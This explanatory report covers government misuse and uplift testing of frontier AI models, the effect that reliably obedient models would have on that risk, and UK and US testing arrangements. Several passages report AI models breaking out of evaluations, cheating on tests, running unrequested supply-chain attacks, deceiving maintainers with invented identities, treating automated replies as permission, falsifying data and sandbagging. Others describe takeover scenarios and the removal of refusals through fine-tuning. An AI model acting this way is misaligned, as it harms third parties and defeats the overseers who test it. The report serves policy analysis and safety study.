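# Government misuse testing of obedient AI models for weapons and cyberattack uplift

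## Obedient models, misuse and the government testers

Governments test how much leading AI models would help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Much of this misuse testing is pre-deployment testing, done before a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic releases the model. The best-known testers are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both also work on the danger of AI models acting against the wishes of the people who run them. Solving that problem would not prevent misuse, because some of the people who run models want to do terrible things. Whether developers will solve it is a separate question from how useful misuse tests would be if they did.

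AISI is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. According to its progress reports, it ran its first pre-deployment tests in the winter of 2023–24. AISI says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. Its listed research areas include cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment (how reliably AI systems behave as intended) and control (how people can oversee systems that are somewhat misaligned). Reliably obedient models would remove most of the reason for research on alignment and control, but research on cyber misuse and safeguards would still be needed.

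CAISI (this report keeps the older initials) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in line with an executive order that has agencies write "super intelligence" or "SI" for AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. They get access to models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes more than a year of CAISI tests in cyber, chemical-biological and other areas relevant to national security.

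The official reason for testing early is to work with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used", in the words of Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology quoted him in a December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Early testing is also meant to inform ministers and allied governments, who would have to respond if a model made some attack much easier.

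### Controllers, misuse and uplift

An obedient model reliably does what its controller intends and takes no significant action of its own against that intention. If it is asked to repair a faulty program and a login page blocks its access to the fault, it stops and asks. Obedience in this sense is very different from goodness, because the same model would help plan a poisoning just as diligently unless someone with more authority over it had forbidden that.

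A model's controller is whoever can give it binding instructions, and there are usually several, ranked by authority. For example, a developer trains the model and sets the outer limits. A clinic pays for access and uses the model to book appointments. A patient on the clinic's website can move an appointment but cannot order the model to read out other people's records. Anyone who holds the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, ranks above all of them, because that person can run it privately and retrain it. With an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, this means anyone who can download them and has the hardware to run the model.

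Misuse is harm that a person intentionally uses a model to cause, as when an extortion gang has a model search for a way into a hospital's network. If the hospital's own AI agent wipes a database because it misread a request, that is an accident. Apart from cyberattacks, governments worry most about misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. A person who asks a model how to culture a dangerous pathogen, intending to release it, is attempting CBRN misuse.

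Uplift is how much a model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task, or reduces the time it takes, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. Suppose two in ten novices complete a laboratory procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and five in ten do when they also have the model. The uplift is 30 percentage points, regardless of the model's score on a biology exam.

Uplift is how much a model helps a human attacker, which can differ from what the model can do alone. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with no planted route in, and that two OpenAI models took it over in every run they completed. The faster of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168. That result is alarming, but AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human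 attacker. An experienced crew might gain little except speed, while an amateur might gain nearly all of their ability to carry out the attack. AISI also noted that the agent could do better with a human steering it.

Safeguards are the measures that stop users getting harmful help: refusals that the developer trains into the model, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and account bans. A cyber classifier is a separate program that detects and blocks requests to attack computer systems. For some tests, the developer gives testers a safeguards-off version of the model, with such measures reduced or removed. When AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber capabilities in 2026, it disabled the model's cyber classifiers "to measure underlying capability", as OpenAI put it. AISI's *Incident Report* gives the same reason for testing with some safety filters disabled and with open internet access. Testers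 cannot learn from a refusal whether the model could have done the task, and an attacker may find a way round the refusal.

### Misuse and loss of control

*Path to Astra*, OpenAI's account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, names two routes to severe cyber harm. Malicious people could use the model, or the model could take unauthorized action. The second route has had an official American definition since October 2026.

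On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and evaluating AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision. The agencies defined an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". These policies and controls are ones the operator imposes to define the task or maintain human oversight. The National Law Review points out that federal cybersecurity law treats a computer system or its information as the target of an incident, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. The agencies defined a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable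 or imminent risk of one.

The agencies call an action "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. Suppose a company's agent copies customer records to an outside server. The action was instructed if a manager ordered it, if a stranger hid the order in a web page that the agent read (security researchers call this prompt injection), or if someone had tampered with the model so that a hidden trigger would cause the copying. The company has a control incident only if the agent copied the records unprompted, for example because the outside server offered a quicker way to finish its job.

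The chief operating officer of the security firm Mitiga, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, calls the exclusion of hijacked agents a blind spot for the companies that deploy them. That is fair from a victim's point of view, but the exclusion helps distinguish misuse from loss of control, because someone who meant harm is behind every prompt injection. NIST seems to want the same separation in its wider guidance. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the institute is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents and a possible second on misuse, malfunction and other harmful unintended actions, with a separate document for agents that stray from their task during training and evaluation.

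The agencies and a 2025 RAND study both use "loss of control" for events that no person ordered, but they differ on scale. Under the agencies' definition, an unauthorized payment can qualify. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, by Somani, Friedman and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, uses the term for larger events, in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI and the consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic.

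If models obeyed reliably, there would be no control incidents as the agencies define them, because the definition requires uninstructed action and a reliably obedient model never takes significant action against its operator's intention. Any remaining harm would be instructed or accidental. Accidents would still happen because operators give careless orders and obedient models can misunderstand or make mistakes.

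Hijacking fits this scheme awkwardly. The agencies classify it as instructed action, but an obedient model serves its controller, and a stranger who plants text in a web page is not the controller. Full obedience should therefore also prevent successful prompt injection. However, the model would serve a thief who logs in with the controller's password or steals the weights as faithfully as it serves the owner.

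### Where the question comes from

People distinguished the two problems before there were government testers. In April 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to define "alignment", a word his field was using loosely. His *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* describes an AI, A, as aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do".

Christiano meant this narrowly. If an assistant buys apples because it wrongly believes its owner wants them, he still calls it aligned, because it is trying to do what the owner wants. An aligned AI would also try to learn more about its owner's preferences, but it can make errors, including moral or psychological ones, and his definition doesn't cover fixing them. He thought that many of those problems were less urgent and would need different techniques.

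Christiano's standard for alignment applies whether or not H is a decent person. If H is planning a massacre, an aligned A is trying to help with it. The standard for an obedient model is higher in one respect, since the model must reliably do what its controller intends, while Christiano's A need only try. But neither standard requires the controller's goals to be good. Christiano was dividing up a research problem, and he left the question of bad operators to others.

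Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, described two ways in which safety failures in advanced AI could cause catastrophe. Systems could strategically pursue dangerous goals, or they could make more innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. The paper laid out optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how hard these failures would be to prevent. In the optimistic scenario, techniques that already existed were largely sufficient, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model toward those they prefer. Even in that scenario, Anthropic listed "toxicity and intentional misuse" among the main risks, along with harm from widespread automation and shifts in international power.

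Anthropic had every reason to hope that alignment would be easy, but it expected misuse to persist even then. It described the remaining risks as extrapolations of problems that people already faced in 2023. That may have been a fair description of the chatbots of the time, but it is harder to apply to models that can take over a hardened network overnight for less than $200.

### Current models do not obey reliably

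The models of 2026 have often disobeyed, so none of this describes them. In July the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed a breach by autonomous agents, and OpenAI later confirmed the agents were its own and had broken out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organisations during its own evaluations. The Mitiga executive counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorized action that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. His own tally is over 80, though he sells security products and his method is not public.

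Models routinely disobey in smaller ways. In AISI's cyber evaluations, a model has to find a hidden string of characters while following set rules, and AISI counts certain violations as cheating. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models that AISI checked in July 2026 tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

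AISI published the most pointed evidence on 28 September, from simulations of GPT-6 Astra. The testers gave the model hard cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every response from the outside world, so Astra could not reach any real system. The testers had also switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, getting malicious code into outside software that others rely on. Its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

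The model also often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

Clearer instructions helped a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published earlier in September, includes figures from AISI's first round of these tests. Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. I don't think treating the behaviour as an accident of vague wording holds up well outside a laboratory. A human contractor would not take silence about the internet as permission to plant malware in a stranger's software, and the October definition covers "implicit" policies for the same reason.

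The results carry a serious caveat, which AISI calls simulation awareness. Astra's reasoning frequently raised the possibility that its environment was simulated, and it sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the 29.2% figure is much weaker evidence of how it would behave on live systems. There is some reason to doubt that it would be this discriminating, because in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went out of bounds.

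OpenAI maintains that Astra is better aligned than Sol, citing its own tests. In one, it gave both models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden way to get the answer in the surrounding test equipment. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden route in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. In another test, where the models hit barriers such as access-denied errors during office work, Sol looked for a way round in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Across 54,218 simulated coding tasks drawn from the company's internal traffic, Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol.

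These findings conflict with AISI's on whether Astra is an improvement, probably because the testers built different situations. OpenAI warns that its planted-route test covers only two services and provides limited evidence about other tasks. The two sets of findings agree that Astra does not obey reliably, as it works around one barrier in five.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days of access to a near-final version of Astra. In one of its tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's output showed awareness of being evaluated in about half of Apollo's samples, and Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way. Anyone who later claimed to have built an obedient model would face the same difficulty, since they would need to show good behaviour in tests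 that the model could not recognise as tests.

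## How obedience changes the danger and the test

Suppose a developer overcame that difficulty and could show that its model reliably obeys. Anyone who wanted to use the model for an attack would still have several steps to get through. They would need command of a model able to help, and the help would have to add something to what books, search engines and accomplices already offered. After that come the practical barriers: a biological attack takes materials, a laboratory and practised hands, and the police may notice. Multiplying the steps together gives the number of extra attacks that succeed because of the model:

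> extra successes a year = people who try × share with access × (chance of success with the model − chance without it)

"Access" here means being able to get the model to help with the attack, which takes more than having an account. The difference in brackets is the uplift. Practical barriers lower both chances, because someone who cannot obtain a pathogen fails whether or not a model has explained how to grow it.

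In a hypothetical case, a hundred people a year attempt an attack, each with a 0.1% chance of success unaided and a 0.5% chance with the model's help. If nobody had the model, there would be on average 0.1 successes a year, or one a decade. The number of additional successes depends on how many of the hundred can use the model.

| Share with access | How it might come about | Extra successes a year | One extra success every |
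|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Refusals hold, and few people can override them | 0.008 | 125 years |
| 20% | Determined users sometimes get round the refusals | 0.08 | 12.5 years |
| 100% | The developer publishes the weights, or thieves steal and share them | 0.4 | 2.5 years |

The uplift is 0.4 percentage points in every row. Obedience changes the share with access, because a stranger is less likely to persuade a model to break its developer's rules if it reliably follows them. Government misuse testers try to estimate the uplift, either directly or through a stand-in such as an exam score. Obedience doesn't change the uplift, because a model that can troubleshoot a virology experiment can do so whoever gives the orders.

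The uplift test is still needed when the access share is low. If the testers found no uplift, the developer could publish the weights and the extra successes would still be zero. If they found 0.4 points, publishing would add about 0.39 extra successes a year compared with the 2% case. Theft can also widen access. Suppose refusals hold access at 2%, but there is a one-in-ten chance that thieves steal the weights this year and spread them. The expected number of extra successes is then 0.9 × 0.008 + 0.1 × 0.4, or about 0.047. Theft accounts for roughly 85% of that, which a government would miss if it checked only the refusals.

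### Where the formula is too simple

The formula treats its terms as independent, and they probably aren't. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research non-profit GovAI, uses a fuller chain of terms for one threat, a lone attacker or tiny group engineering a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti estimated how many people there are of each type, how many of them could make the virus, how much operational hurdles such as the police would reduce that number, and how many would try in a given year. Two more terms cover how often an attack starts an epidemic and how many people then die. He left out access because he was estimating the risk before any safeguards.

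Righetti then supposed that AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus and helped them write satisfactory attack plans. The number of capable people rose more than ten-fold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rose only about seven-fold, from 0.15% to 1.05%. The chance rose less because he assumed that most of the newly capable people were less inclined to attack. In his model, 0.06 in a million graduates would try each year, compared with 0.3 in a million people with laboratory PhDs.

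The 0.06 was double his starting figure for graduates, because people who know that AI improves their odds may be more willing to try. In his model, raising only the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% left expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their inclination to try to one in a million left them below 33,000. Making both changes raised expected deaths above 100,000.

The same thing can happen in the invented case. If published weights drew in another 100 attackers, putting 200 people into the formula would give 0.8 extra successes a year. The right answer is 0.9, because the newcomers would not have tried without the model, so their whole 0.5% chance of success counts as extra.

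Righetti's numbers are very uncertain, and his 90% range for the 1.05% figure runs from 0.15% to 12.75%. Six specialists and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the model gave a lower median of 0.6%. They had read his reasoning first, so their rough agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be.

The uplift also depends on who is attacking. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, wants testers to specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, funding and time before they run a test. A trial with novices measures the uplift only for novices, and a state laboratory might gain far less or far more. Strictly, the formula should be calculated separately for each kind of attacker and the results added up.

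### What experts forecast for biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and studies expert predictions, ran a survey in 2025 that gives real estimates to compare with the invented ones. It asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely humans were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median specialist put the risk at 0.3% a year at baseline and 1.5% if AI matched the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in virology experiments.

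Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030, but the institute, working with SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. By the specialists' own reasoning, their estimate should by then have been closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%.

The survey estimated the effect of mitigations for a different scenario, in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The specialists' median estimate of the risk was 1.25% without mitigations. It fell to 0.4% if governments required companies to keep the weights of leading models closed and guard against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), and required firms that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. These measures removed about nine-tenths of the increase in risk, as much as cutting access from 20% to 2% does in the invented case. But screening orders is a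 practical barrier that has nothing to do with access, so we can't infer from the survey how much reliable refusal would achieve alone.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a later survey by the institute with 77 different people. Although o3 had passed the virology test by then, their median was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader event that included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. They then learned that in a laboratory trial, novices with language models did no better than novices with only the internet. The median among the 65 who answered again fell to 0.2%. Asked to imagine a repeat in which the models made novices five times as likely to succeed, the panel raised its median only from 0.3% to 0.7%. One would expect the estimate to rise by less than fivefold if laboratory skill is only one barrier among several. *The Reality of AI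 and Biorisk* (2024) argues on similar grounds that analysts should study the whole chain, including materials and laboratory facilities, and stop relying solely on tests of what models know.

None of these medians is strong evidence on its own. In the later survey's first round, the middle half of answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. The survey also counted accidental releases as "human-caused", so part of its baseline does not involve attackers.

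### What obedience removes

Obedience would make misuse tests easier to trust. Testers currently have to worry that a model will sandbag, meaning it deliberately performs below its ability, or that it will behave differently when it recognises a test, as Apollo Research suspected of GPT-6 Astra. A reliably obedient model would do its best when told to, and it would behave the same way in a test as outside one unless its controller had ordered otherwise.

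An obedient model would follow its developer's orders over the government tester's. A company that feared a bad result could therefore secretly order its model to fail the hard virology questions, and a more obedient model would fail them more convincingly. Testers would have less reason to suspect the model of underperforming on its own initiative, but as much reason as before to check the company. They would want to know what instructions the model had received and whether the copy they were testing was the one customers would use.

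Even if the company is honest, a poor score would not prove that the model is safe. The machine learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe", as Zhang reports. Obedience would remove one reason for this, the chance that the model is hiding what it can do. Testers would still have to find the prompts, tools and methods that produce its best work, and an attacker with more time might find better ones.

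Obedience would also eliminate unrequested harm, such as Astra's supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulations. The formula counts only attacks that somebody wants, so it never included this harm.

### What obedience changes

When models refuse requests today, they do so because they were trained to, and they do it inconsistently. In *LLM novice uplift on dual-use in silico biology tasks* (2026), a trial in which novices did biology tasks on a computer, 89.6% of participants reported that, despite the safeguards, they had little difficulty getting dual-use information, which is useful for both legitimate research and weapons work. These are self-reports, and the participants weren't asking for a weapon. Still, the access share for this kind of information looks closer to nine in ten than two in ten.

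An obedient model refuses what its controller tells it to refuse. If a developer forbids help with growing dangerous pathogens, the model will refuse that help however cleverly a user words the request. The developer can also lift the rule for a vaccine laboratory that it has vetted.

The rule can fail when the model misjudges who is asking or what they want. A user may still get help by falsely claiming to work at that laboratory, or by splitting one dangerous question into thirty that look harmless.

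Obedience reduces ordinary users' access to dangerous help but increases it for the people with the most authority over the model. A model trained to refuse may refuse even its own developer's staff, at least until someone retrains it. A fully obedient model refuses only when its rules tell it to, so a rogue employee with the authority to change those rules can remove the restriction.

### What obedience leaves

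Several kinds of attacker keep most or all of their access. Criminal customers get whatever the developer permits, which can be a lot in cybersecurity, because a gang looking for flaws in someone else's network makes much the same requests as a company testing its own. Insiders and password thieves keep their access. States may be able to compel a developer to cooperate or build their own models, which would make the state itself a dangerous controller.

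Open-weight models are the hardest case. Zhang notes that attackers who have the weights can disable outside monitoring and filters, and can remove the model's refusals through fine-tuning, a round of further training. They can also train in new harmful abilities. The developer can't see any of this or recall the copies. An attacker who holds the weights outranks everyone else who might control the model, so its obedience works entirely in the attacker's favour. Open models trail the best closed ones by some months, so an uplift test on a closed model also indicates what everyone may soon have.

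### Who gives the orders

On the optimistic reading, obedience shrinks the misuse problem to a manageable size. If a few responsible companies control the most capable models, and those models refuse reliably, the access share might fall from 20% to 2%, preventing nine-tenths of the extra attacks. The companies also have addresses, lawyers and reputations, which makes them far easier to supervise than a hundred anonymous attackers. The drop to 0.4% in the 2025 survey gives this view some support. However, it depends on every company with a comparable model, and its staff, being responsible and remaining so.

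On the pessimistic reading, what happens with obedient AI depends decisively on who commands it. Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) argues this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people across the board. Herd expects the first AGIs to take orders, because such systems look easier to build and correct than ones with good values of their own, and because the people in charge like power.

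Herd doubts that the first controllers would then stop everyone else from building the same thing. Stopping them would take sabotage followed by elaborate monitoring, and it could fail or escalate to nuclear war. More and more people would therefore command systems that can improve themselves, until someone orders their system to hide, grow stronger and take over. He compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma played once, by a growing number of players, in which whoever attacks first probably wins.

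He raises objections to his own argument. Nuclear deterrence has held so far, though among only nine countries, and a small group of controllers with similar values might act together to stop the spread. After debating it with readers, he concluded that the world could survive a handful of such systems under a few governments, but not indefinitely. One reader objected that attackers have that kind of advantage in biotechnology and perhaps nowhere else. If that reader is right, there is much less pressure to strike first.

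Herd's scenario is speculative, and he calls it frighteningly likely rather than inevitable. But the narrower point about command doesn't depend on a takeover. The formula counts every success as equally bad, yet two people who can give a leading model any order they like might do more damage than twenty amateurs who have coaxed some virology advice out of it.

The physicist Michael Nielsen goes further in his 2025 talk *ASI existential risk*, arguing that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence is the raw power it would confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not it ever escapes control. He also argues that much well-meant alignment work speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities.

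The gap between the two readings depends mainly on how many people end up commanding the models. If the number stays small and governments can watch those people, the optimistic reading holds up fairly well, and uplift tests help governments decide how closely to watch. If the number grows, the tests mostly measure how severe the coming harm will be.

### Models that obey only within the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents, at least in high-stakes settings such as government, be loyal to the people they work for only within the bounds of the law. Such an agent would refuse to commit a crime even if its controller ordered it to. They call agents without that limit "AI henchmen" and warn that a government staffed largely by them would be much more prone to tyranny.

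Older proposals of this sort had programmers translate a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think that is no longer necessary, because current models can read and reason about laws as written. They would also place legal duties on the agent itself. *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critical evaluation by Hernandez Delgado (2025), identifies their central innovation as giving the agent duties without the full rights of a legal person.

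The follow-up report, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, compares this with another remedy for bad orders, giving models moral values that no controller can override. The report argues that law is better because elected legislatures enact it, its sources are written down, and there are established ways to settle disputes about its meaning. It also notes that human officials hesitate to break the law because of their conscience or their fear of prison or disgrace, and that a merely obedient agent would by default lack many of these restraints.

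Obedience alone gives people at the top of the ranking more access, and law-following would reduce it. A rogue employee who ordered the model to help grow a pathogen for release would get the same refusal as a stranger on the internet. Law-following would do much less against someone who holds the weights. One reader of Herd's post complained that people can easily turn an open model with good values into one that merely takes orders, without much loss of ability, and the same is presumably true of a model trained to respect the law. A state could also pass a law authorising its own weapons programme.

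Deciding what is illegal is itself hard. Breaking into a network can be a crime or a paid service depending on whether the owner agreed, and the model may have only the user's word for that. The workshop's participants also pointed out that law varies between jurisdictions, that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic rules, and that somebody would have to choose whether the agent reads a statute by its text or by its purpose. Models are improving quickly at legal reasoning. According to the report, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. But exam questions supply the facts, so they don't test whether a model can tell when a criminal is lying about them.

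In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) say it is essential to verify that agents will obey the law even when told not to, before a government entrusts them with its power. Even if an agent refused every illegal order, testers would still need to measure uplift to learn how much it could help an attacker who had trained the refusals out.

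## What the testing agreements give the UK and US governments

To measure how much a model could help an attacker who has trained out its refusals, testers need the model itself, ideally a version without safeguards and before anyone else has it. If the developer publishes the weights, testers can download them, but by then nobody can recall the copies. Before release, and at any time for a closed model, only the developer can give testers access. Neither British nor American law requires this, so both governments can test these models only if the developers agree.

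### AISI's access

AISI gets its models through voluntary agreements. On 8 July 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that the institute already had pre-deployment access to recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Microsoft had agreed in May to testing. The word "core" presumably excludes minor versions, and the companies decide which models to send.

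This access grew slowly. In May 2024, six months after AISI's founding, a Commons committee expressed "major concern" that the institute still lacked access to developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the committee's chair to explain the institute's change of name from Safety to Security. His letter gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the risks the institute focuses on (Kyle, 2025). In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" to have had Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

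The companies give AISI their models to test, and AISI says that its close work with the companies also brings "privileged access to their development approaches" and lets it support their decisions about safety. A tester who knows how a company built a model has a better idea of where to look for dangerous abilities.

Testers may also get to run models with fewer restrictions than any customer. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran 122 cyber tests on agents powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with internet access on and the companies' cyber classifiers off. In ten of the runs, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5 agents. One agent researched the maintainers of a real open-source project, invented online identities and tried to persuade a maintainer to approve malicious code. It failed, and AISI found no resulting harm outside the tests. Incidents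 like this give developers a good reason to be wary of lending out versions with the safeguards off, but an obedient model would remove that reason.

AISI has the money, staff and computing power to use what the agreements give it. It has £66 million a year, 100 or more technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities, and it can award more than £15 million in research grants. On 24 October 2026 the government said it would invest an additional £120 million in the institute, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will give up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's biosecurity initiative. Those credits are separate from AISI's budget, but they are something else ministers could lose if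 relations with the companies worsen.

### CAISI's agreements

The American centre began in 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2024 it reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which quotes those terms, notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company.

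The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation. CAISI kept testing much the same things, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their existing agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier lab was now taking part, though Meta was not among the five companies with agreements.

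NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. Developers give CAISI models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed, and CAISI can assess the models again once they are public. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they regularly send feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from across government. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. This matters most for nuclear weapons, because testers can't check a model's answers against secret data on an ordinary company server. The government shares information with the developer, which decides whether to make what NIST calls "voluntary" improvements to its product.

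By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models. The count seems to include tests carried out after release, so we can't tell from it how many models CAISI tested early. NIST's announcement also mentions no minimum testing period and no penalty for a company that withdraws. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the think tank Third Way that argues for mandatory vetting, objects that labs can leave a voluntary framework at any time.

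CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (8 November 2026). AISI's extra £120 million is worth more than a decade of CAISI's funding. CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, four days after he became director, reportedly because of his Anthropic ties. He had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

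Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The public has little way to judge who is right, because CAISI has stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped. By then OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

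### Executive Order 14409

President Trump created a separate route on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. The full text is the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, with advice from several other offices, to set up a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark of cyber ability and set a threshold on it.
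2. A developer with a model in progress can ask the government whether the model is above the threshold. The NSA director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
3. If the model is above it, the model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
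4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals.

The developer can decline at every stage, and the order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. The government would get at most thirty days with the model. Those days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. If a bank received a model in March and the public received it in May, the government's access would have been in February.

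To get access, the government must also accept requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property, permitted use and nondisclosure. These protect the developer and reduce the chance that someone steals the model through the government. The order does not require the agencies to tell the public what they find.

The biggest gap for misuse testing is that the order covers only cyber ability. A model that could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold, and the order would give the government no special access to it. CAISI might still test the model under its own agreements. The order doesn't name CAISI, and gives its parent, NIST, only a consulting role.

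The Congressional Research Service noted that the order's review could also miss dangers if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short. The order relies on money that agencies already have, so it is unclear who will pay for some of the new work.

*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, Reuters, 2026) reported that a White House official said on 3 August that the administration had finalised the tests. The official didn't immediately explain what the tests would measure or how agencies would report the results. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the lack of a public definition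 of a covered frontier model, the lack of explicit criteria for trusted partners, and the NSA director's role in both setting and applying the standard.

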